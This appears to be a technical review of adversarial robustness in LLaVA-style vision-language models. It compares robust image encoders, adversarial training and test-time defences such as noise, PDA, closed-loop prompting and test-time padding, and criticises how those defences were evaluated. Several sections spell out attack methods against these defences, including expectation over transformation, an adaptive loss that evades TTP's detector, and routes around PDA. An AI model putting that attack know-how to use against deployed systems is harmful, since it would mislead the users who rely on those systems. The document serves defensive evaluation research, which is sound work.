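The two studies tested four encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone (ViT-B/16, ResNet-101, WideResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L) and two much larger ones. *Robust-LLaVA* calls the larger two ViT-H (632 million parameters) and ViT-G (1 billion), and Malik and colleagues call them AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. For comparison, the CLIP encoder in LLaVA has 304 million parameters. The developers of the larger two first trained them adversarially on web-scale image-text data, using CLIP's frozen text encoder as the classifier, and then fine-tuned them adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255.

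*Robust-LLaVA* reports robust accuracies of 40% to 85% for the two large encoders on ImageNet and five other datasets. The smaller ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 stayed below 60% on every dataset. Ordinary CLIP also did much worse than the large encoders.

Part of the large encoders' lead may come from the design of the test, because the diagnostic scores them on matching images with CLIP's text embeddings, which they were trained to do. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, doesn't use those embeddings. The ImageNet result also isn't strictly zero-shot, because both the robust encoders and the map were trained on ImageNet images.

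An encoder can also score low either because it loses most of its accuracy under attack or because it classifies clean images badly. An encoder with 45% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy loses little accuracy under attack, yet it ranks below one that drops from 85% to 50%. Reporting the clean accuracy of the mapped features next to the robust accuracy would distinguish the two cases. The attack is also weak, because it uses ten steps, a loss that doesn't favour any particular wrong class, and a quarter of the budget used in the encoders' training.

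### Full models with AdvXL encoders

*Robust-LLaVA* trained LLaVA-1.5 with each of the two large encoders, using LLaVA's usual two training stages. The table gives scores on 500 images per dataset under an ensemble attack like the one from 2024, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO, CIDEr | Flickr30k, CIDEr | TextVQA, accuracy | VQAv2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.57 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
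| FARE⁴ | 35.14 | 18.47 | 9.70 | 28.94 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 34.56 | 17.61 | 8.88 | 31.92 |
| AdvXL-H | 73.60 | 34.62 | 15.90 | 48.80 |
| AdvXL-G | 76.59 | 38.75 | 14.54 | 49.28 |

The model scores more than twice as high with AdvXL-G as with FARE⁴ on both captioning datasets, 1.7 times as high on VQAv2, and 1.5 times as high on TextVQA. A single APGD run at 4/255 reduced accuracy on OK-VQA to 43.76% with AdvXL-G and 29.88% with FARE⁴, and on VizWiz to 28.09% and 24.31%, respectively.

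These gains come with little loss of performance on most clean images. The clean COCO score is 110.40 with AdvXL-G and 117.26 with FARE⁴, and clean VQAv2 accuracy is slightly higher with AdvXL-G. The loss is larger on TextVQA, where accuracy is 24.34% with AdvXL-G, 33.40% with FARE⁴ and 44.08% with CLIP. A user who mostly needs the model to read signs and labels in unaltered photographs would be better off with FARE⁴ than with AdvXL-G.

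The diagnostic therefore picked two good encoders. It would be more useful to know whether the diagnostic would also have rejected bad encoders and ranked the rest correctly.

### What the diagnostic did not test

The next table shows average scores from Malik and colleagues for the same kind of LLaVA model, with attacked scores from their ensemble at 8/255. The captioning averages cover COCO and Flickr30k, and those for question answering cover OK-VQA, TextVQA, VQAv2 and VizWiz. AdvXLCLIP-L is related to the AdvXL encoders but is smaller, and it had the web-scale adversarial training without the ImageNet fine-tuning.

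| Encoder | In the diagnostic | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes | 100.34 | 1.09 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | yes | 54.33 | 7.26 | 10.12 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | no | 85.63 | 11.18 | 13.12 |
| FARE⁴ | no | 87.56 | 13.03 | 14.19 |
| AdvXL-H | yes | 82.89 | 32.93 | 21.28 |
| AdvXL-G | yes | 85.71 | 34.39 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | no | 96.10 | 41.57 | 25.92 |

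AdvXLCLIP-L, the best encoder in this table, was not included in the diagnostic, so its success isn't evidence that the diagnostic works. Malik and colleagues chose it for their final model because of its full-model scores and because it has the same architecture as CLIP's encoder. The gap between AdvXL-G and FARE⁴ isn't evidence either, because FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ were also not in the diagnostic.

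Only three robust encoders appear in both the diagnostic and the full-model comparison: ViT-B/16, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G. ViT-B/16 ranked last of the three in the diagnostic, and its full model also came last, but a random guess would have picked the last-place encoder one time in three. The comparison has no full models for ResNet-101, WideResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-L, the other encoders that scored poorly on the diagnostic.

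ViT-B/16's result is also less clear than it looks from the averages. (The paper reports a question-answering average of 10.12, but the four scores it lists average 8.97. Both are below FARE⁴'s 14.19.) Even without an attack, the model captions images and reads text poorly, with a COCO score of 77.31 and 9.80% accuracy on TextVQA. But *Robust-LLaVA* found that under a single APGD run at 2/255, average accuracy on VQAv2, VizWiz and OK-VQA was higher with ViT-B/16 (39.9%) than with FARE⁴ (35.0%). At 8/255, FARE⁴ was ahead, with 28.0% against 23.9%. The encoder's main weaknesses are captioning, reading text and strong attacks.

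Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images and text together is the critical factor, and that scale alone is insufficient. Comparing their encoders can't separate the effect of text from the effect of scale, because ViT-B/16 was trained with neither text nor web-scale data and is much smaller than the AdvXL encoders. A fair test would need an encoder trained adversarially on a web-scale set of images without text.

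A better way to test the diagnostic would be to run it on all the encoders in the table and compare its ranking with the full-model ranking. The full-model scores already exist, so this would only require fitting a few linear maps.

### The encoder's effect and the effect of retraining

When researchers train a new LLaVA around a robust encoder, the encoder is harder to attack, and the connecting layer and language model also learn to use its features. *Robust-LLaVA* presents both as advantages over FARE, which was designed as a plug-in replacement for CLIP.

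A control in the same paper shows that retraining alone doesn't make a model robust. The control is LLaVA trained around an ordinary ViT-L/14, an image classifier without adversarial training. Its clean COCO score is 106.53, close to AdvXL-G's. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, it scores 6.71, while the AdvXL-G model scores 93.21.

The control doesn't show how much retraining adds when the encoder is already robust, but results for FARE⁴ give a rough estimate. At 8/255 under the ensemble, its average captioning score is 13.6 in *Robust-LLaVA*, which uses it as a plug-in without retraining LLaVA, and 13.0 in the 2026 study, which retrained LLaVA to work with it. The question-answering averages are 13.2% and 14.2%. Retraining seems to have changed these averages little, although the 2026 version also takes larger images. The VizWiz score, however, rose from 12.4% to 23.9%.

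The 2026 comparison is cleaner because every encoder in it went through the same two training stages. The abstract attributes gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points over plug-in baselines to robust encoders and end-to-end training. These gains match the gaps between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE⁴ in the table above, so if FARE⁴ had the same retraining, the encoder accounts for nearly all of them. Both encoders are ViT-L/14 networks, so model size can't explain the gaps, which leaves the encoders' adversarial training as the main remaining explanation.

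Sim-CLIP⁴'s scores in the 2026 study call for more caution. They equal those in *Robust-LLaVA* to the second decimal, both on clean images and at 8/255, although Malik and colleagues say they retrained this encoder for larger images, which should have changed its scores at least slightly. The 2026 scores may come from the older model.

### TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ on ImageNet and COCO

In the 2024 study that introduced FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the same four robust encoders both as classifiers and inside LLaVA-1.5, which allows a more direct check. They used much stronger attacks than PGD-10, so the results show how well robustness in classification predicts robustness in captioning even when the attacks are good at finding damaging perturbations. All scores in the table are for a perturbation limit of 4/255.

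| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA² | 37.3 | 27.0 | 30.3 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE² | 16.6 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 44.3 | 31.9 | 35.3 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 31.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 33.3 | 32.4 | 40.9 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 30.5 |

TeCoA⁴ beats FARE⁴ by 11 points on ImageNet but scores lower on COCO (35.3 against 40.9), Flickr30k and TextVQA. Its small lead on VQAv2 is within the sampling error for 500 images. ImageNet is an even worse predictor when TeCoA² is compared with FARE⁴, since TeCoA² is four points better on ImageNet but more than ten CIDEr points worse on COCO.

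The four encoders can be compared in six pairs. At 4/255, the encoder with higher ImageNet accuracy also has the better COCO score in three of them, which is no better than chance. At 2/255, this holds for only one pair, FARE⁴ and FARE². The average over the 13 other datasets correctly predicts the better encoder on COCO in five pairs at 4/255 and four at 2/255. It is a better guide than ImageNet accuracy, but six pairs from four encoders are too few to say how much better.

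The likely cause is TeCoA's training on ImageNet's class names, which can distort the features for anything else. To caption a street scene, a model may need its encoder to represent a kerb, a crowd or a person's posture, none of which helps to choose among those classes. Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy solution for this distortion. TeCoA also allows changes in vector length, but retraining LLaVA's connecting layer could correct those.

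The clean scores support this explanation. On COCO, LLaVA keeps 40% of its clean score with either encoder, so TeCoA⁴'s lower score under attack comes from its worse captions before the attack. But on ImageNet, TeCoA⁴ keeps 59% of its clean accuracy and FARE⁴ keeps 47%.

The results on individual classification datasets are also consistent with this. TeCoA⁴ has higher robust accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which contain artistic renderings and sketches of ImageNet classes, and on OxfordPets, whose cat and dog breeds overlap with ImageNet's. FARE⁴ does better on CalTech, Cars and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

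FARE⁴'s half-point lead in the 13-dataset average is less meaningful because it depends on PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour. Both encoders score 50.0% on clean PCAM images, which is chance for two classes. At 4/255, FARE⁴ scores 50.2% and TeCoA⁴ drops to 44.0%. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. An encoder that gives the same answer for every image can look perfectly robust on a dataset like this, so a diagnostic should leave out datasets where clean accuracy is no better than chance.

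The result also depends on which VLM uses the encoder. On OpenFlamingo at 4/255, FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ on COCO by only 1.2 points (22.8 to 21.6), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The ImageNet ranking still predicts captioning robustness poorly on this model, since TeCoA⁴ leads by 11 points on ImageNet but has no advantage in captioning.

The AdvXL encoders may show the same problem with class labels. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H both had web-scale adversarial training, and AdvXL-H then had further adversarial training on ImageNet classes. In the tests of Malik and colleagues, LLaVA's clean accuracy on TextVQA is 42.26% with AdvXLCLIP-H and 20.96% with AdvXL-H. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, AdvXLCLIP-H still does better, with 17.76% against 8.12% on TextVQA and a score of 57.23 against 43.90 on COCO. The extra training on class names apparently damaged features LLaVA needs to read text.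 Someone who chose between the two encoders by robust accuracy on ImageNet might well pick the worse one for LLaVA.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarially training the parts of the model other than the encoder, using both a robust and an ordinary encoder. During training, they kept the encoder frozen and attacked the whole model's sequence loss with three steps of PGD at 4/255. By default they did this only in LLaVA's second training stage, in which the model learns to follow instructions.

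With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training reduced both clean performance and robustness. The average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The paper reports averages of zero under the ensemble at 8/255, although its detailed results include a few scores slightly above zero, such as 1.26 on COCO and 1.10% on VQAv2. Even randomly shuffled human captions score higher than 1.26 on COCO. Under a weaker attack, a single APGD run at 4/255, the COCO score was 4.12 with adversarial training and 12.86 without it.

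Adversarial training in both stages reduced clean performance slightly less, with averages of 60.8 and 38.6%, but it didn't produce useful robustness either. Malik and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which such training also failed on ordinary CLIP.

A plausible explanation follows from the argument about dogs and cats. PGD can move a frozen CLIP encoder's features almost anywhere, so during training the language model repeatedly receives features that suggest one thing with a caption that describes another. Its best option is to rely less on the image and write captions that fit many photographs, which lowers the clean score without helping against an attacker. Blank images could test this, since a model that had learned to ignore the image would give them much the same captions as it gives photographs.

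Adversarial training did help when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble at 8/255, the average captioning score rose from 41.6 to 43.5, in addition to the gain of more than four points in question answering. The clean averages fell from 96.1 to 92.1 for captioning and from 51.9% to 49.4% for question answering.

The captioning gain is small enough to be uncertain with 500 images per dataset. The COCO score improved by three to four points at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but if the three tests used the same images, they aren't independent confirmations. The question-answering gain is better supported because accuracy rose on all four datasets, with gains ranging from about two points on TextVQA to more than five on VQAv2.

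Training the vision encoder as well made the model less robust. The average captioning score under the ensemble dropped from 43.5 to 35.1, even though the clean score rose slightly. Malik and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses some of the robust features from its earlier training. A few PGD steps on LLaVA's small instruction set are probably a poor substitute for adversarial training on web-scale data.

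### Resolution, language-model size, multiple encoders and prompts

Other parts of a VLM's design could also affect its robustness. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) varied them one at a time in LLaVA-style models that had no adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 examples from each of six datasets with the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method and with 100 steps each of PGD and APGD. Their main results are for perturbations of up to 8/255.

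The ordinary encoders differed clearly only under the weakest attack, which takes one step. Under that attack, COCO scores were about 94 with either CLIP or SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, 82 with DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and 69 with an ImageNet classifier. Under APGD, all four scores were between 2 and 8. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps only against simple attacks. In the AdvXL results, however, diverse data helps a great deal when models are trained on it adversarially.

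Higher image resolution gave mixed results. Increasing it from 224 to 336 pixels with CLIP raised the COCO score under APGD from 6.32 to 12.54, but increasing it from 224 to 384 pixels with SigLIP lowered the score from 7.32 to 6.90. A larger image gives the attacker more colour values to change, so the better score with CLIP may only mean that APGD's search had not converged. The 2026 ensemble reduced the COCO score of a 336-pixel CLIP model to 1.63 at the same budget.

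Language-model size illustrates the problem better. The table compares LLaVA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters at 8/255.

| Dataset | 7B, PGD | 7B, APGD | 13B, PGD | 13B, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 22.84 | 12.54 | 14.60 | 6.98 |
| OK-VQA | 20.46 | 15.68 | 15.65 | 23.13 |
| TextVQA | 10.13 | 8.08 | 9.08 | 10.45 |
| VQAv2 | 27.07 | 26.73 | 34.49 | 33.56 |

On OK-VQA, the larger and smaller models show no difference in robustness when each is judged by its lower score under PGD and APGD. Under APGD, the larger model scores 23.13% and the smaller one 15.68%, but plain PGD reduces the larger model to 15.65%, so APGD missed more damaging adversarial images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues find no consistent benefit from a larger language model and suspect that the attack has already ruined the features it receives.

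Later results support the idea that the encoder matters more than the language model. *Robust-LLaVA* optimised images at 4/255 against LLaVA with FARE⁴, then tested them on LLaVA with AdvXL-G, which uses the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The second model's COCO score fell only from 110.40 on clean images to 108.24 on the optimised ones.

Adding a second encoder doesn't protect a model either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined DINOv2 with CLIP and used APGD to alter the image that DINOv2 received, while CLIP received a clean one. The COCO score fell from 113.75 to 5.99, or from 125.94 to 25.23 with SigLIP in place of CLIP. A real attacker would alter one image that both encoders process, and *Robust-LLaVA* tested this case with a single APGD run at 4/255.

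| Encoders in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 12.35 |
| FARE⁴ | 117.94 | 61.07 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 93.21 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 18.07 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE⁴ | 116.79 | 64.76 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.89 | 94.44 |

Each pair scores only slightly higher under attack than its weaker encoder would alone. On clean images, the pair with CLIP scores nearly the same as CLIP alone, which suggests that the language model relies heavily on CLIP's features, even when an attacker corrupts them. Testing only the robust encoder in such a pair would badly overestimate the full model's robustness.

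Changing the prompt takes little compute, and in the 2024 study it substantially improved LLaVA's results under APGD. Bhagwatkar and colleagues either told the model that the image might be adversarial or put a random sentence before the request. In *Robust-LLaVA*, which used the stronger ensemble at 4/255, the best prompt raised the COCO score only from 2.98 to 5.32 with ordinary CLIP, but from 76.76 to 87.74 with AdvXL-G.

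In both cases the best prompt was a random sentence with no warning about attacks, so it is unlikely that the prompt worked by making the model's answers more cautious. More probably, the perturbation was tuned to the original request and lost some of its effect when the wording changed. If so, an attacker who knew the new prompt could restore much of the lost effect.

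## Testing randomised and test-time defences

Some defences work at inference time and leave the model's weights unchanged. They add noise to the image, pad its edges, reword the question or average the answers over several altered copies of the input. They need little or no training, and papers often report large gains for them under PGD. But they are harder to test than a robust encoder, because PGD needs a useful gradient through every operation between the pixels and the answer. A defence can disrupt that gradient so that PGD fails to find adversarial images that would still fool the model.

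### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model processes the image. A tiny change in a value almost always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't update the image. The model then looks as accurate under PGD as on clean images. But 103 rounds to 96 and 105 rounds to 112, so the defence can turn an attacker's change of 2 into a change of 16 in the model's input.

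Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common gradient masking was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Of nine defences from a single conference whose developers claimed white-box security, seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. If a defence uses rounding, for instance, an attacker can apply the real rounding operation when computing the model's output and treat the derivative of rounding as 1 when computing the gradient.

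An adaptive attack is one designed to break a particular defence. Papers on defences began to include adaptive attacks, but many of these attacks were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. A defence that withstands the adaptive attack in its own paper may therefore still be breakable, because the attack may have missed the defence's weakest part or stopped too early.

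### Expectation over transformation

Random defences mask gradients in another way. If the defence makes a new random choice $r$ for each image, such as a noise pattern or a crop, the attacker can't know which choice the perturbed image will meet. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that works on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(f_r(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

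Here $f_r$ is the defended model with random choice $r$. At each step the attacker draws $m$ random choices and averages their gradients:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

PGD then moves each colour value by the sign of $\hat g$.

One sample is not enough, because its gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose the gradient for a single colour value is +4 for 40% of the random choices and −1 for the other 60%. The average is $0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 1 = +1$, so the attacker should raise the value. With one sample per step, however, the gradient is negative 60% of the time, so the attacker would usually lower it.

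| Samples averaged per step | Chance of moving the value the right way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 16 | 93% |

Running more steps doesn't fix this. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so rare large gains count no more than frequent small losses. Over a hundred steps with one sample each, the value drifts towards the lower edge of its budget, which is the wrong edge. An attacker who instead draws one random choice and keeps it for the whole run optimises against a choice that the defence may never make again.

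Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means, because the same image can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A sensible definition uses the chance of a right answer on the worst allowed image:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} \Pr_r\big[f_r(x')\ \text{is correct}\big]$$

### Noise in front of an undefended LLaVA

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues reported that random noise restores much of an undefended model's performance. Their ensemble attack had reduced the scores of LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder to almost nothing. When they added uniform or Gaussian noise to each image before it entered the model, scores on captioning and question answering rose to levels comparable with those of robust models, while clean scores changed little.

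Their measurements of the features suggest why. For plain CLIP, the average cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and its clean version was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with it. As noise increased, the features of attacked images also moved much further than those of clean images. The perturbation seems to depend on a precise arrangement of pixel changes, which noise disrupts, whereas the content of an ordinary photograph survives. Noise only partly restores the features, since 0.71 is still below the similarity of about 0.95 that their adversarially trained model had with or without noise.

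The main result assumes a grey-box attacker, who has the weights but does not know what the user does to the image afterwards. This is a reasonable model of someone who builds doctored images against the public version of LLaVA and posts them online. An operator who adds noise without disclosing it would probably be safe from many of those images. But the result does not show that the noisy model is robust. Its weights are the same, other harmful images may exist within the same budget, and an attacker who suspects noise can search for them. The result also cannot be compared directly with the scores of robust encoders, which were tested against an attacker who knew the whole model.

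Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects noise. They added EOT to the ensemble, averaging the loss over several noisy copies drawn from a range that covered the noise in use, and found that noise still helped substantially. However, they say the gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical black-box defence. If the operator draws new noise for every query, it is hard to see what more a fully white-box attacker could know, because the EOT attacker already knows everything except the noise, which nobody can know in advance. The remaining difference would be the strength of the search, and the scores under EOT would then be loose upper bounds on robustness.

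Noise can give classifiers a guarantee if the model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed this method, randomised smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the most common class has probability at least $p$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 0.58. A perturbation at 1/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.52 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so at this noise level the guarantee doesn't cover even the smallest budget in common use.

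### PDA

Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation (PDA), the 2026 defence by Xu and colleagues, randomises the text instead of the image. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini by default, rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions, each about a single visual fact. The VLM answers all fifteen. The language model then merges each group of three into one answer, and PDA takes a majority vote over the resulting five. Xu and colleagues cite randomised smoothing as their inspiration, but its guarantee doesn't apply to PDA, which randomises the wording and not the pixels that the attacker changes.

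The attacks were standard PGD at 2/255 and EOT over the paraphrases, over the decompositions and over both. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2 and on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic object images.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, undefended | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQAv2, undefended | VQAv2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| EOT, paraphrases | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| EOT, decompositions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
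| EOT, both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

Xu and colleagues argue that PDA's gains are real because its accuracy does not collapse under any version of EOT and stays well above the undefended model's. Two results in the table cast doubt on whether the attacks were strong enough to show this. Averaging over both sources of randomness matches the real defence most closely, yet on VQAv2 it lowered PDA's accuracy by only one point, while averaging over decompositions alone lowered it by five. A larger set of random choices needs more samples for a reliable gradient, so the joint attack had probably not converged. The undefended model also kept at least 40% accuracy on VQAv2 under all of these attacks, whereas stronger attacks at the same budget had reduced it to 2.9%.

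Other differences between the attack and test conditions helped almost as much as PDA did. Randomly augmenting the attacked images, without any rewording, raised the undefended model's VQAv2 accuracy from 45% to 70%. This is consistent with the perturbations being tuned narrowly to one image and one question.

The tests on closed models also may not isolate robustness. Xu and colleagues built adversarial images with PGD on LLaVA and sent them to commercial systems. With PDA, accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 67% to 76% for GPT-5, from 61% to 70% for Claude and from 67% to 72% for Gemini. But PDA also raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-D images from 62.5% to 75.8%, so asking fifteen questions instead of one may simply produce better answers. Crediting PDA with robustness here would require the same commercial systems' accuracy on unaltered images with and without it.

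A more direct test of PDA would use VEAttack, which damages the encoder's patch features without using any question, so no paraphrase can interfere with its search. If the features no longer show a dog, fifteen questions about the dog will mostly get wrong answers, except those the language model can guess. Alternatively, since PDA writes its sub-questions without looking at the image, the attacker can generate a few hundred himself and use EOT to make LLaVA answer as many as possible wrongly. Neither attack requires gradients from GPT-4.1-mini.

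### Closed-loop bidirectional prompting

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defends CLIP as a classifier while keeping both encoders frozen. One small trained network turns the class texts into extra tokens for the image encoder. Another turns the resulting image features into a shift in the text prompts, so the class vectors adapt to each image. This loop starts from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and runs once by default. The defence repeats this for 32 randomly augmented copies of the image and averages the results, giving more weight to copies whose features agree.

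Trained on 16 images per class, the method kept an average accuracy of 65.08% across 11 datasets under 100-step PGD at 1/255. The best competing method, which learns fixed prompts, kept 34.61%. Much of the method's accuracy may come from the random copies. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, a version without the fixed starting text or either small network still scored 84.46%, compared with 92.01% for the full method. That version presumably still averages over augmented copies, which is the part most likely to mislead PGD.

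Liu and colleagues tested with expectation over transformation (EOT), comparing one and four gradient samples per step. They ran the same attack on R-TPT, an earlier defence that adjusts the text prompt for each image using augmented copies of the image. DTD is a dataset of textures. The "transfer" models were trained only on ImageNet.

| Dataset and model | R-TPT, 1 sample | R-TPT, 4 samples | Closed loop, 1 sample | Closed loop, 4 samples |
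|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, transfer | 15.72 | 12.77 | 34.28 | 28.72 |
| Caltech101, transfer | 51.27 | 45.80 | 79.55 | 73.14 |
| DTD, 16 images per class | 20.69 | 17.31 | 22.93 | 19.28 |
| Caltech101, 16 images per class | 65.92 | 57.44 | 68.64 | 60.37 |

Increasing the number of samples from one to four lowered every score by about three to eight points. These figures give no evidence that adding more samples would stop helping the attacker.

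In the last two rows, the closed-loop model trained on 16 images per class scores much lower than in the main results, although both tests use 100 steps at 1/255. With one sample, it scores 22.93% on DTD, compared with 57.57% in the main results, and 68.64% on Caltech101, compared with 92.01%. The paper does not explain the difference. The main attack may have reused a fixed set of random copies, since Liu and colleagues stress that the EOT test did not fix the random seed. If so, the main scores are far too high. The model's advantage over R-TPT in these two rows is only two to three points, whereas the text emphasises the gap of 27.34 points for the transfer model on Caltech101.

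Their own results at a larger budget support the same conclusion. The model trained on 16 images per class scored 47.34% on DTD at 4/255 under ordinary PGD, but 19.28% at 1/255 with four EOT samples. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, so if both tests used the same images, the 47.34% figure must be at least 28 points too high.

Restarts also had a large effect. Liu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 85.2% on OxfordPets and 57.6% on DTD with a single PGD run, but 54.9% and 37.8% with eight independent runs. A drop of 20 to 30 points from seven extra runs strongly suggests that one run was inadequate, and eight were probably too few. The defence's lead over the best competing method, which faced only one run, shrank from 44 points to 14 on OxfordPets and from 25 to 5 on DTD.

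Part of the drop may come from chance instead of a better search. Suppose an image counts as broken if any of the eight runs ends in a wrong answer. If each new run had a 6% chance of a wrong answer because the defence drew unlucky copies, seven more runs would leave $0.94^7 \approx 65\%$ of the previously correct images. That would explain nearly all of the drop on both datasets, even if the attack found no worse images. As a control, the evaluator could test the same attacked image eight times. The evaluator could then score the image from each restart on fresh random copies and use the one with the lowest average accuracy.

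So neither test shows convergence. The restart figures might overstate the damage from the search, but the EOT figures probably understate what a full attack could do. A run with more samples and more restarts should be stronger than a run with only one of these changes.

Liu and colleagues defend their method partly on the grounds that gradients pass through the whole pipeline, including both small networks, both encoders and the averaging weights. The only discrete step is the choice of which copies to compare, and the attack treats that choice as fixed. This answers concerns about rounding and similar operations well, but it does not address randomness. They also point out that their method stays ahead of R-TPT in all eight comparisons under EOT and ahead of the single-run competitors after eight restarts, which suggests some real benefit, though a much smaller one than the main results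 imply.

They add a theorem about stability. If one pass of the loop shrinks differences between features by a factor $q < 1$, a perturbation $\delta$ can move the loop's final features by at most

$$\frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|$$

where $L_x$ is the most that the features can move per unit of pixel change before the loop acts on them. They measured $q$ at about 0.0001, so dividing by $1-q$ makes almost no difference. The loop then hardly amplifies the perturbation, but the theorem doesn't make $L_x$ small, and the image encoder is still ordinary CLIP, whose features small perturbations can move a long way.

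### Test-time padding

A defence can also try to detect attacked images and treat only those. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds a border to the image and compares CLIP's features before and after. If the cosine similarity is above 0.8, it counts the image as clean and classifies it as usual. Otherwise it makes 64 augmented copies, adjusts the border's colours with one gradient step to make the predictions more confident, and combines the copies. With a black border, detection accuracy averaged 98.5% over eight datasets.

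Under 100-step PGD at 4/255, the defence raised average accuracy from 0.0% to 39.7% for a small CLIP model and to 51.6% for the largest one tested, with almost no loss on clean images. But Li and colleagues don't describe an attack through the detector and the padding. If PGD attacked plain CLIP, these scores measure how well the defence handles images not designed to defeat it. Their results for other attacks are consistent with that. On both datasets tested, the defence was less accurate under the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method than under the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack (51.8% against 54.1% on flowers, for example). A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one unless the iterative one is optimising against something other than the defended model. The comparison is loose because the two attacks may have had different budgets.

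An adaptive attack on the detector is easy to write down. Let $s(x')$ be the cosine similarity between the features of $x'$ with and without the border. The attacker maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x') + \lambda\,\min\big(0,\ s(x') - 0.8\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that disappears once the similarity exceeds 0.8. Above that threshold, the detector passes the image to plain CLIP, which has no protection. The detector is deterministic when the border is black or white, so one gradient per step is enough. It is unknown whether most images have a version that both fools CLIP and evades the detector, but plain CLIP's accuracy of 0.0% at this budget suggests that fooling it takes less than the full budget, which leaves some for evading the detector.

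### Minimum evidence for a test-time defence

The attack has to run through every step of the defence, including noise, augmentation, detection and voting. If a step has no gradient, the attacker needs a differentiable substitute for it. If the defence uses a closed language model to write questions for the VLM, the attacker can target the VLM's answers to those questions. The same attack should reduce the undefended model's performance to almost zero.

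For a random defence, evaluators should increase the number of gradient samples and restarts until the score stops falling. This can take a lot of computation. With 100 steps, 16 samples, 8 restarts and 32 augmented copies, each of which the defence encodes twice, closed-loop prompting would need 819,200 passes through the image encoder per image. Evaluators can reduce this by attacking a smaller version of the defence. Liu and colleagues found nearly the same PGD accuracy with 8 copies as with 32.

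Gradient masking can't affect a gradient-free attack, so running one is a useful check. Square Attack, one of the four parts of AutoAttack, changes random squares of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss. Liu and colleagues ran only AutoAttack's two APGD parts, which both depend on gradients. If Square Attack breaks images that PGD could not, the gradients are misleading. If it fails, that is weak evidence for the defence, because random changes search hundreds of thousands of colour values inefficiently. Against a randomised defence, the attack should average the loss over several random draws before keeping a change, or it will keep changes that raised the loss only by chance.

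Testing the defended model on adversarial images made against the undefended model takes little extra work, since the evaluator usually has them already. If these images lower the defended model's score further than the direct attack does, the direct attack has failed. A high score on them is much weaker evidence of robustness, because any defence that disrupts perturbations tuned to another pipeline will achieve one. For each image, the evaluator should then take the most harmful version that any of the attacks found and score it on random draws that no attack has used.

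## What the scores say about other attacks

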